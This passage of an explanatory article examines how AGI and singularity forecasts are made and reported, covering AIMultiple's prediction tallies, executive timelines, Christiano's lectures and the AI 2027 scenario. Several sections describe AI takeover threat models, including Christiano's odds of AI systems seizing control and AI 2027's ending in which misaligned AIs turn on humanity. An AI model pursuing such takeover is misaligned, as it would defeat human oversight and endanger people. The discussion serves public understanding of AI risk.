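| March 2026, OKDiario | "Just four years" | March 2030 |

Hambleton (2024) reused the *Popular Mechanics* headline for *Humanity May Reach Singularity Within Just 7 Years, Trend Shows*, published 14 months after the first reports. Repeating "7 years" made the implied date more than a year later, although nobody had revised the forecast. The article also credits the seven-year prediction to Kurzweil, whose date for the singularity was still 2045.

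OKDiario's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (2026) did shorten the wait by the three years that had passed since the first headlines, but it used the same data. According to the article, editing took 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and takes about 2 seconds "today", although 2 seconds was the average for 2022.

If 2 seconds really were the average in March 2026, there would have been no progress for more than three years, and a fall of 1.5 seconds in 11 years would put the target in 2033, seven years away instead of four. If the old trend had continued, the average would have been about 1.3 seconds by March 2026. The article's figures don't support its headline on either reading. Further down, OKDiario does tell readers that near-human translation isn't AGI and that machines are not about to outthink humanity.

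Sciencing's article is just as divided. Its title says the singularity is "coming fast", but its last paragraph says that better translation software is no reason to expect it soon.

Translated has added another measure of progress. The company's *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft* still describes a steady fall in editing time towards a "singularity". *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities*, also from Translated, instead charts progress towards "language singularity" in errors per 1,000 words, with median and top translators for comparison. A machine could pass one of these tests years before the other.

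*The translation singularity* (2026), a blog post from the rival vendor Tomedes, says that Translated had aimed to match the top 1% of professional translators by 2025 and that the deadline passed. Tomedes has an interest in saying so. Translated's *The Power of Languages* is more cautious, describing the use of 20 million hours of processor time in 2025 to "approach" language singularity.

### How AIMultiple counts to 10,000

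AIMultiple collects other people's forecasts and doesn't measure anything itself. The firm first published its page on the singularity in mid-2017 and has rewritten it many times since. The main author is Cem Dilmegani, the firm's principal analyst, who misdated Samotsvety's forecast, as described earlier. The number of predictions and the answer at the top of the page have changed a good deal.

| Version | Predictions claimed | When AGI or the singularity will arrive |
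|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1,700 | Before the end of the century |
| May 2025 | 8,590 | Around 2040 according to researchers, around 2030 according to entrepreneurs |
| November 2026 | 10,000 | Between the late 2020s and early 2030s |

AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?*, the early 2024 version, was based on five surveys. A year later, Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* had five times as many predictions, 8,590 in total. The page doesn't show how that total was calculated, but its 5,288 survey respondents, 3,290 answers on Metaculus and 12 prominent individuals add up to it exactly.

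The 3,290 predictions are the combined answers to four Metaculus questions, so someone who answered all four is counted four times. Metaculus is open to anyone, so nearly four in ten of the "8,590 scientists', leading entrepreneurs' and community's predictions" may not have come from scientists or entrepreneurs.

The survey total also has problems. Dilmegani writes that 550 people answered Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, but they invited roughly that many and received 170 replies. The 2025 list of surveys also includes one of 475 people that, as Dilmegani notes, did not ask for a date.

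Dilmegani's current total consists of more than 6,000 people in 11 surveys, 3,900 predictions from Metaculus and the betting sites Manifold and Kalshi, and 18 individuals. Nearly two-thirds of the survey respondents (3,868) come from AI Impacts' surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 18 individuals, who include the company leaders newspapers often quote, make up less than 0.2% of the 10,000.

#### Averaging different events

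Dilmegani sorts the forecasts into three categories (surveys, prediction markets and individuals), takes a weighted average within each category for each year, and plots the results. A survey of 2,778 researchers is entered as a summary date, such as 2047, so the averages are not based on 10,000 separate dates. The downloadable data behind the page's charts and tables consist of 274 data points.

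The method note doesn't say how the weights work, but the 2025 version lists two forecasts from 2022 that are hard to combine. In one, 172 people expected an AI to pass a demanding Turing test in 2029. In the other, 81 people were asked what date "top forecasters" would name for the first AGI, and they answered 2035, so they were predicting other people's forecasts. Averaging the two dates, weighted by number of participants, gives 2031, which was neither group's answer.

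A change in the survey question can also look like a change of opinion. In May 2026 a reader asked why scientists on the graph expected AGI in 2045 when asked in 2012, but in 2068 when asked in 2018. Sıla Ermut, Dilmegani's co-author, replied that researchers had seen more of the difficulties by 2018 and may have become more cautious. A simpler explanation is that the 2018 survey set a harder milestone. It asked about machines able to do 99% of all paid tasks, while Müller and Bostrom's 2012 milestone covered most human professions.

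The graph is supposed to show "the anticipated year of the singularity", although most of its sources asked about AGI or something less advanced. Dilmegani writes that the singularity is "also called" AGI, and that superintelligence is another name for it. But the page also defines superintelligence as a stage beyond AGI, and reports Müller and Bostrom's finding that it could follow up to 30 years later. A reader asked in January 2024, "Are you calling the realization of AGI the singularity?" and got no reply.

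#### Two answers on one page

At the top of the November 2026 version, Dilmegani says AGI will arrive between the late 2020s and early 2030s. Further down, he says most surveys give a 50% chance of AGI between 2047 and 2061. Even 2047 is more than a decade later than the dates at the top, even though survey respondents made about 60% of the 10,000 predictions.

The earlier date is closer to the forecasts of prediction markets and company leaders. There is a reasonable argument for preferring these sources, because most of the surveys predate the rapid progress of 2024 to 2026, while people on forecasting sites can revise their answers every day. Dilmegani mentions that timelines have shortened since ChatGPT but doesn't explain why readers should set aside the surveys. The newest survey, by the Forecasting Research Institute, still gave a conditional date of 2050 in spring 2026. If the earlier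 date proves correct, the markets and executives will have predicted it, and the thousands of survey respondents included in the total will only have made the sample larger.

Some errors on the page have lasted for years. Its list of individuals gives 2040 for Patrick Winston, the AI researcher who complained in 1982 about his field's history of exaggeration. In November 2021 a reader pointed out that Winston had been joking. Winston had said that for 50 years people had been promising human-level AI in 20 years, and that "forced into a corner, with a knife at my throat", he would say 20 years too. Dilmegani thanked the reader and admitted, "We should have read the source more carefully." Five years later the entry still gives 2040, with a note that the date is tough to estimate.

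Dilmegani has corrected other mistakes. The early 2024 version said that 50% of Müller and Bostrom's participants thought AGI likely by 2040, which misreports a probability as a share of people. Later versions describe the 50% as a probability.

The compilation is most useful as an index. It links to dozens of forecasts and shows that entrepreneurs have tended to give earlier dates than surveyed researchers. Readers still have to follow the links to find out what a particular group expects and which milestone its forecast refers to.

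### "Scientists reveal the exact date"

One of Dilmegani's mistakes spread before he fixed it. The 2025 version gives 2040 as the date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but the survey's date for a 50% chance was 2047. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* repeated the wrong year and replaced the 50% chance with a certainty, claiming that AGI would be achieved "by 2040 at the latest".

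The article's subheading says the new analysis cut 20 years from earlier predictions. That figure also depends on the wrong date. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the halfway date moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

Live Science also reported a 50% probability that human-level AI would arrive "between 2040 and 2061", based on averaging the data. Dilmegani had meant that the dates by which the surveys gave a 50% chance of human-level AI fell within that range. Much of the probability may lie before 2040 or after 2061, so the chance of arrival between those years need not be 50%. The "2026" in the headline came from one person, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

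The *Daily Mail* published its version on 11 October 2025, under a headline that began "Scientists reveal the exact date when technology will surpass human intelligence". Shimabukuro, the editor of an online education journal, reprinted long extracts that autumn. The extracts give no exact date. According to them, experts "differ wildly", most think the singularity is probably about 20 years away, and the consensus is around 2040, which was then 15 years away.

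BB.LV's *Humans Will No Longer Be the Most Intelligent Beings on Earth* (2025), from a Latvian news site, retold the story the same day, drawing on another outlet, Focus. Its opening also promises an exact date. It then says that some experts think the singularity "could happen in just three months". That was roughly the time left until January 2026, the earliest date consistent with Amodei's "as early as 2026". Several paragraphs later, it says that most experts expect the singularity in about 20 years, so a reader could come away with either estimate.

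BB.LV describes the 8,590 as "scientists and entrepreneurs", which leaves out the Metaculus users. It also explains that AI must reach AGI before the singularity can occur. That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't fit the figures, which come from a page that treats the two as one event.

By 2026 the web page was being called a study. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* cites "a 2025 study that analyzed over 8,000 predictions", which appears to be AIMultiple's. The word "study" suggests a fixed piece of research with a consistent method, but AIMultiple had already changed the number of predictions and the conclusion on its page.

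#### What Dilmegani said about the executives

Dilmegani was more sceptical than the headlines suggested. He told the *Daily Mail* that optimism about AI attracts investment, and that two of the company leaders it had quoted "run loss-making companies that depend on investor confidence". According to his own page, entrepreneurs give earlier dates than researchers, which is to be expected because they benefit from interest in AI.

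AI company executives gain from attention, which is a good reason to look for other evidence before accepting an executive's date. This doesn't prove the date wrong, because executives also see unreleased systems that outsiders don't. Translated and AIMultiple gain from attention too. Translated sells machine translation. AIMultiple reserves its most detailed data for premium members and gives anyone who wants to republish its findings a ready-made citation that links back to its site.

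Despite this warning, Dilmegani's own forecast has moved closer to the executives' dates. It now appears under the title "10,000 Predictions Analyzed", so a reader could easily mistake it for the view of 10,000 people.

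## Dates given by company leaders and prominent researchers, 2024 to 2026

Newspapers often quote the dates given by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both published forecasts in essays, with qualifications that some headlines included and others omitted. Other leaders gave dates in interviews or on stage, with few qualifications for reporters to include.

### Altman's "few thousand days"

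Altman (2024) wrote in *The Intelligence Age*, a post on his personal website, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)". He added that it might take longer, "but I'm confident we'll get there". He is confident that superintelligence will arrive, but he calls the date only "possible", which could mean almost any probability.

Counting in days also makes the wait sound shorter. Altman posted the essay on 23 September 2024, so two thousand days would end in March 2030 and five thousand in June 2038.

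The *Fortune* headline *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (Morris, 2024) is fair, since "could" means roughly the same as Altman's "it is possible". Fox Business' *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think* leaves out the possibility and the number, though the article quotes his whole sentence. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares we could have superintelligence* keeps "could" in the headline, but its first sentence describes humanity as "on the brink of a superintelligence revolution", when a few thousand days means a wait of five to 14 years.

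TechSpot noted that OpenAI was trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion at the time. That context is useful to readers, although a forecast this vague would have done little on its own to attract investors.

By early December 2026, only about 800 days had passed since Altman's 2024 forecast, so the time it allowed had not run out on any reading. Altman has since made the forecast harder to judge. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告：AI失控将是灾难性的，大多数人可能丧命* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider, he said in July 2026 that the singularity had already arrived. The article uses the word in its usual sense, which requires AI to have surpassed human intelligence. If Altman meant that, he was claiming that superintelligence arrived about 650 days after his forecast, but if he meant something milder, the forecast has not yet come true.

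In January 2025 Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. AI Forecast Ledger, a site that tracks public predictions about AI, marks this forecast as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

### Amodei's earliest date

In October 2024 Amodei published an essay about the good that "powerful AI" could do. He thought such systems could arrive as early as 2026, but warned that they could take "much longer". He did not call 2026 the most likely year or give a probability for it.

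The Decoder reported in its headline that Amodei considered AGI possible in 2026 but thought it "could take much longer". The site kept both ends of the range, although in 2023 it had dropped the word "weak" from a Metaculus forecast. It also remarked that Amodei was in effect admitting he had no clear timeline. The headline says "AGI" where Amodei wrote "powerful AI", but the article explains the substitution.

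Other outlets changed Amodei's forecast more. Fast Company (2024) kept "as early as 2026", but said his essay was about superintelligence and that his own term was "strong AI". Marketing AI Institute's *Anthropic CEO Makes Radical New AI Predictions* says he "confidently predicts" a future of doubled lifespans and cured diseases that could begin to unfold in 2026. As The Decoder reported, Amodei expected the medical advances within five to ten years *after* powerful AI arrived. The institute used the earliest date for powerful AI as the date its benefits could begin, and described Amodei as confident although he had openly admitted uncertainty.

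In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI might be only a year or two away, but might also be "considerably further out". Fortune (2026) accurately reported that it might arrive "as soon as the next one to two years", but left out the possibility that it would take much longer. Amodei also asks readers to *suppose* that a "country" of 50 million geniuses appeared somewhere on earth in about 2027, a thought experiment that is easy to mistake for a forecast. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), based on an advance copy, quoted his warning that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power".

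| Statement | Forecast | Earliest date implied | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | As early as 2026 | 2026 | Could take "much longer" |
| Amodei at Davos, January 2025 | Within two to three years | None; latest date early 2028 | None reported |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Late 2026 | None |
| Amodei, January 2026 | As little as one to two years away | Early 2027 | Could be "considerably further out" |

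Kanchwala reports the Davos remark secondhand from another outlet. The remark described AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks", so the four milestones differ slightly.

Between the two essays, Amodei's earliest date moved from 2026 to 2027. This doesn't make the first forecast wrong, because an earliest date can pass without anything happening. For the same reason, a forecaster can keep issuing such dates for years without being refuted, so they deserve less attention than they get. Anthropic's March 2025 statement is easier to refute because it named a window that ends in a few months.

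### Musk's "next year"

In April 2024 Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, told an interviewer that AI smarter than the smartest human was coming "probably next year, within two years". Reuters put the prediction in a headline as "next year", leaving out "probably" and "within two years".

AI Forecast Ledger lists Musk's prediction as AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and marks it as missed. A more generous reading would have given him until April 2026, which has also passed. At Davos in January 2026, he said that such an AI might arrive by the end of 2026 and would arrive no later than 2027.

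This headline distorted Musk's forecast only slightly, since his own qualification added just a year and he attached no condition. But readers in 2026 needed to know that he had said almost the same thing in 2024. A repeated forecast of "next year" looks like news each time unless the reporter includes the previous deadline.

### Hassabis and Legg

Some 15 years after co-founding DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the interview series The Big Interview that there was "maybe 50% chance" of AGI in the next five to ten years. During 2026 his dates moved closer and no longer came with odds.

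| When | Wait | Dates implied | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | "Maybe 50%" |
| April 2026 | Within five years | By April 2031 | Very likely |
| May 2026 | Four years or sooner | By May 2030 | "Could" |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | 2028 to 2032 | Not stated |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Not stated |

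The April and June figures come from 澎湃新闻's *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The May figure comes from Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), which also quotes Hassabis saying that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity". Kanchwala warns that other outlets cite longer windows from early 2026, so exactly how his forecast changed is disputed.

Hassabis gave no probability for "two to three years", so it could be a central estimate with half the probability outside it, or the limits of what he considers plausible. Most reporters did reasonably well with what he gave them. The headline in 澎湃新闻, a Shanghai news site, gives both the old window and the new one, so readers can see that the forecast moves. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026) says that AGI "may" appear in two to three years, and that Hassabis finds consistent reasoning and original ideas missing in today's models. Kanchwala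 adds that definitions differ between forecasters and that agreement on a number "doesn't prove it right".

程 (2026) was less careful. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* opens with a bold line in quotation marks saying that AGI will "fully arrive" within two to three years. Other reports quote Hassabis as saying "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer", which are much vaguer.

The same article also gives a different version of Hassabis's test for AGI. According to Kanchwala, the test is to train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. In 程's version, the cutoff is 1901 and the system must produce Einstein's 1905 papers. Either test would be much harder than the milestones most forecasters use, and headlines about "AGI" arriving in 2028 did not indicate this.

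Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has been more precise. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and gave 65% as a provisional estimate. By "Minimal AGI" he means, roughly, a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can, which is a lower bar than rediscovering relativity. Digg, a news aggregator, ran the headline "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot". The headline includes the forecaster, the milestone, the deadline and the probability, and omits only that the figure was provisional.

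Legg's forecast has also been unusually stable. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) recounts that in 2011 he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. If no such system exists at the start of 2028, the outcome will be one that Legg told readers in advance had a 35% chance.

### Christiano's three years

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026 and gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November. His forecast, unlike the others, is about an AI takeover. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening of the first lecture at length, including what Christiano called his most important sentence, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

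Christiano defined a takeover as a situation where AI systems "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He found it hard to say what a "high" risk of takeover meant. If development went as fast as possible, he thought the chance was "something like a coin flip". He hoped governments would slow development, which he thought would lower the risk, but not to a level he found acceptable. He thought much of the risk was more than a year away, but he also saw "meaningful risk" in the next six to 12 months.

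In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview published a few days later, Patel (2026) pressed Christiano for a figure for the coming year. Christiano answered that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went full speed ahead. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

That left reporters with several events, two deadlines and at least three probabilities. The headlines and titles divided them up as follows.

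| Writer or outlet | Event in the headline | Deadline | Odds | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs, *Newsweek* | Death from an AI accident | None | "Most likely reason" | None |
| Dellinger, *Gizmodo* | Death from an AI accident | None | "Most likely thing" | None |
| Field, *Forbes Australia* | AI outsmarting human control | Three years | None | None |
| Wilkins, *Futurism* | Being "dead or enslaved" | One year | "Could" | None |
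| Patel | AIs able to overthrow the government | 12 months | "Could" | None |
| Constantin, *TNW* | AI takeover | Next year | About 10% | None |
| EconoTimes | AI takeover | Three years | Near 50% | If labs fail to act |

Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, writes of a "three-year alarm bell". She quotes Christiano's sentence about high risk in full, so she doesn't exaggerate it, and his word "high" was already vague. But she leaves out the coin flip and the condition attached to it, which showed listeners what he meant by "high". Someone who saw only the headline could take three years as a countdown. She also calls Christiano "formerly of OpenAI" without mentioning his new board seat.

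*AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) takes its headline from another line in the lecture. Christiano had said that this was true "for most people in this room", a qualifier that Gibbs quotes but the headline omits. *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* (Dellinger, 2026) mentions the audience in its headline. Christiano was ranking causes of death over a lifetime and gave no date. Heart disease, the leading cause in the United States, accounts for about one death in five, so an AI accident could be someone's *most likely* cause of death and still be fairly unlikely. Wells gives the fullest account, but one subheading reads that AI "will probably kill most of us", which Christiano does not say in the passages Wells quotes. Christiano put a takeover at about even odds in the fastest case, and thought it "reasonably likely" that many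 people would die if one happened.

*OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) strays furthest from its source. The quotation behind the headline puts the chance of AI problems preventing normal life within a year at "maybe 20 percent", because you are dead, enslaved or affected by "collateral damage". The headline mentions only the two worst outcomes, and the 20% appears only in the body of the article. Wilkins also changes the period for the coin flip from the next three years to "the next year or so". The 20% doesn't contradict the 10% that Christiano gave Patel, since the larger figure includes people affected by failures short of a takeover.

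The title of Patel's own episode says we "could be 12 months away" from AIs able to overthrow the government. The one-in-three chance and the condition that nobody slows down appear only in the description below it.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, shows that even a short headline can include a number. "About 10%" is a little firmer than the original "more like 10% than 1%", which is a statement about the order of magnitude. Directly under the headline, Constantin says that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, and the article reports that the risk is higher if developers race. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) includes both a number and a condition in its headline, "if Labs Fail to Take Proactive Steps". It is the most informative headline of the seven, and its accuracy does not make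 it less alarming.

### The New York Times columns of March 2025

Reporters can also endorse a forecast themselves. In March 2025, two columnists at *The New York Times* told readers to take seriously the idea that AGI could arrive soon. *Q&A* (2025), an interview in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes both columns and then presents the case against them.

In March 2025, Ezra Klein published a conversation with Ben Buchanan, the Biden administration's former adviser on AI. Klein said that one person after another from AI laboratories and government had come to him saying, "It's really about to happen." His sources expected AGI in two to three years, or between March 2027 and March 2028. The headline was "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", but "knows" is much too strong for a forecast by officials and engineers.

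Kevin Roose, the paper's technology columnist, wrote that what was happening in AI was "bigger than most people understand". He expected one or more companies to *claim* they had built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. This was a safer prediction than Klein's, because a company can make such a claim whether or not it is true.

Both columns relied heavily on testimony. People inside AI laboratories are well placed to know what their systems can do, and an official who has talked to several laboratories may notice a pattern that no single engineer would. But these sources worked on the same technology, followed the same results and heard the same forecasts, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than ten independent estimates. AI Impacts' 2023 survey had given 2047 for a harder milestone, which suggests that opinion outside the laboratories was much more varied.

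#### What the critics objected to

In the CJR interview Max Read, a journalist who writes about technology, said he didn't fault anyone for betting that AI would be the biggest story of the time. He objected to the term "AGI", arguing that it has no accepted, measurable definition and encourages people to imagine a single moment, like Frankenstein's monster waking, when everyone agrees it has arrived. In his view AI is spreading gradually through business and politics, and journalists should report what it is already doing.

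Read also thought that journalists who announce AGI help the companies raise money. He cited OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which allowed OpenAI to end the partnership once its board declared that it had achieved AGI. The word therefore had a commercial value to OpenAI that few readers would have known about. He disagreed that the press was underestimating AI, and he said the best-known technology columnists at the largest papers were "unquestionably non-skeptics".

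Read said that none of this requires thinking AI doesn't work. He suggested comparing AI to the printing press, and asked for an article explaining why readers should believe the promises about AI after those about cryptocurrency had failed.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry, told the US Senate in May 2023 that "we're not that close" to AGI "despite all of the media hype". He gave no date or probability, so it is hard to say when the statement would become false, a defect it shares with the forecasts he was criticising.

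Belsunces Gonçalves distinguishes ordinary hype, which rises and collapses around a particular product, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. He argues that investment continues because nobody can check such a promise in the present. The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise, including what AGI means, what it would be used for, when it would arrive and how it would make money. On the last point, it cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI as a system that generates at least $100 billion in profit.

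The paper argues that AGI appears both close, which justifies spending money now, and far off, which means nobody has to answer for a missed deadline. On this view, the qualification in Amodei's "as early as 2026", which the paper reports as "or much later", contributes to this effect, which is awkward for anyone who wants forecasters to express more doubt.

This argument has some merit, but the paper doesn't distinguish vague hedges from stated probabilities. Someone who adds "it may take longer" can never be proved wrong, whereas a forecast of a 65% chance before 2028 can be checked against the result. Over many such forecasts, anyone can see whether the forecaster's percentages are accurate. The paper includes Legg's 2011 estimate in its list of shifting timelines, although that estimate had a date and a probability and has hardly changed in 15 years. The paper also says that timelines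 often follow funding cycles and competitive pressure, but it is a theoretical paper that illustrates this claim with selected statements and doesn't test it.

#### The reply from climate coverage

Shakeel Hashim had already answered much of this in December 2024 in *The media reckons with AGI*, written for Nieman Lab's annual predictions about journalism. Hashim edits a newsletter on AI and was grants director at Tarbell, which funds AI reporting, so he had a stake in more coverage. He began with James Hansen, the NASA scientist who told the US Senate in 1988 that people were changing the climate. Hashim wrote that journalists spent decades giving equal weight to both sides, which led the public and politicians to take the problem less seriously.

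Hashim feared a repeat with AGI. Most journalists he raised it with assumed it was marketing, but people at the companies sincerely meant to build it, and many expected to succeed within two years. Independent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio took the possibility seriously, and even Yann LeCun, a long-standing sceptic at Meta, spoke of AGI arriving in a decade or two. Hashim conceded that the insiders "could be wrong", as others had been before. But he argued that if they were right, a handful of companies would make decisions for everyone while the press paid no attention.

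The comparison with climate science is weaker than it looks when applied to dates. Other scientists could check the measurements and models that Hansen's colleagues published, but much of what AI insiders know comes from unreleased systems that nobody outside the company can examine. Climate scientists also came to agree on the main finding, while AI researchers' dates still differ by decades. Belsunces Gonçalves draws the opposite lesson from climate history, noting that companies manufactured doubt to delay regulation and suggesting that uncertainty about AGI can also serve the industry.

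But most of what Hashim asked for doesn't depend on a date. He wanted newsrooms to expand their coverage, examine how police and armies might use such systems, and ask whether governments were prepared. A newspaper can do all of that while telling readers that nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Read's objection applies to the announcement that AGI is coming in two to three years, and Hashim's argument gives little reason to print that announcement without the doubts about it.

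### What 2026 added to the dispute

Later statements seem to strengthen Read's point about definitions. In July 2026 Altman said the singularity had arrived. In October Hassabis said AGI, a lesser milestone in most people's usage, was two to three years away. In an article about that interview, 程 joked that the AGI "next door" had already arrived the month before. In November Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. Altman, Hassabis and Christiano all follow the technology closely, so they disagree because they use the words for different things, not because they don't know what it can do. There has been no moment when everyone agreed that AGI existed.

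The dates themselves give the critics less support. Musk's was wrong, but the period that Klein's sources named hasn't begun. Hassabis, who long gave later dates than Altman or Amodei, now gives dates closer to theirs. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and more accurate than most other groups of forecasters.

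The claim that insiders know more than the public has also gained limited support. AI Forecast Ledger lists Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by the end of 2025 as another miss. Yet Axios reported in January 2026 that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's own products, so his forecast was nearly right for his own company, though wrong for others. Insiders see new systems early, but they may assume that the rest of the world will adopt them just as quickly.

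Self-interest now explains less of what insiders say. Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, told Patel that AI laboratories should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, a position that is unlikely to attract investors. When he joined the board, he said that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned shortly before the lectures, warning that the race to build more powerful AI threatened humanity's existence.

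Wilkins is suspicious of this for a different reason, and asks why anyone who believed such things would stay at one of the companies. Christiano answered in September that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and he also took a seat on its safety committee. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is the best use of his position, but this doesn't affect whether 10% is the right number. Christiano offered some evidence for that number that outsiders can check, including hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month.

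## The AI 2027 scenario and the reports that its authors had delayed it

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis each gave a date in a sentence or two, but on 3 April 2025 five writers led by Daniel Kokotajlo published their forecast as a month-by-month story, with two endings, footnotes and a set of supporting forecasts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems go from clumsy office assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence in under three years. Nine months after it was published, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast date for the destruction of humanity, and several said the date had moved from 2027 to 2034. His median date for AGI had moved by less than three years in that time.

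### A story and a separate forecast

In the story, AI agents become good enough at writing software in 2027 to speed up AI research. In the summary on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of co-author Scott Alexander, the machines pass the human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028, while the United States and China race each other and cut corners on safety. If the machines' goals conflict with ours, they could turn on people from about 2030, once they have automated enough of the economy to manage without us. They do so in one of the story's two endings, "race". The other, "slowdown", is more hopeful.

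AI 2027 gave readers conflicting guidance on how literally to take its dates. Its authors called the story their "best guess" and said they aimed for predictive accuracy. They also called it one of many possible futures, and compared writing it to predicting how a third world war would go if it broke out in 2027.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a separate document, explains where the dates came from. It estimates when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI efficient enough that the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 copies for every research engineer it employs, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch also took part.

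The forecasters used two methods. One extends a trend measured by METR, an AI evaluation group, which rates an AI by how long the hardest tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. In early 2025 a leading model could do 15-minute tasks with 80% success. The other method estimates when AI will reach the top score on a set of AI research tasks, then adds time for what those tasks leave out, such as enormous codebases and vague instructions. Each forecaster then adjusted the results for factors that neither method covers, such as geopolitics.

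| First superhuman coder, as of April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the trend in task length | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Top benchmark score, then the remaining gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Everything considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

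Each entry gives a median and, in brackets, the range that the forecaster thought 80% likely to contain the date. No forecaster's final median was 2027. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch called 2027 "conceivable" and explained why its own median was more than eight years away.

### Why readers took 2027 as the prediction

A story that always picks the most likely next event will usually move faster than its author's median forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* explains this with three possible shocks: a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. Suppose each has a 30% chance and would slow AI down. Each one is unlikely, so none goes into the story. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The story therefore leaves out a delay that its authors think will probably happen. This is how 2027 could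 be their single most likely year while their median forecasts were later.

People who had seen only the title could not have known this. In *Comments on AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic found the name "very odd" because the forecasters' medians were 2028, 2030 and 2033. If those medians were right, 2027 would probably pass without the forecast events, which would discredit the warning just before people needed it.

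Lifland replied that all the story's authors had a modal year of roughly 2027 and gave at least about a 20% chance of superhuman coders by then. Kokotajlo, whose median was early 2028, gave nearly 50%. The team had already spent more than a year on the project by the time Kokotajlo's median moved later than 2027, and Lifland thought 2027 was about as defensible as 2028. But he conceded that the team would lose credibility if 2027 passed without superhuman coders, and that perhaps it should have given the story a longer timeline.

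The title "AI 2027" was a reasonable choice for Kokotajlo, whose median forecast was within months of that year. It suited Lifland less well, because his median was three years later. Alexander acknowledged the uncertainty in the subtitle of his launch post, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but the title spread without the subtitle.

The website's layout probably contributed too. The interviewer Daniel Filan said on AXRP that visitors read the story first and have to click through to appendices for the numerical forecasts. When Lifland asked the LessWrong critic where the authors had sounded confident, the critic withdrew the word "confident" and said "precise" would have been better. Lifland pointed out that a popular YouTuber had joked about all the caveats. Both were right, because the authors hedged repeatedly, but readers remember a story with specific months better than they remember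 the hedges.

Within a few weeks, by the team's count, almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 website and 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo also appeared on *The New York Times*' technology podcast and on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read the scenario. On the podcast Interesting Times, the columnist Ross Douthat introduced Kokotajlo as "herald of the apocalypse" and said his forecast suggested that by 2027 "some kind of machine god may be with us". Douthat did say "may", but his introduction didn't include the odds.

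### A trend that barely depends on its starting point

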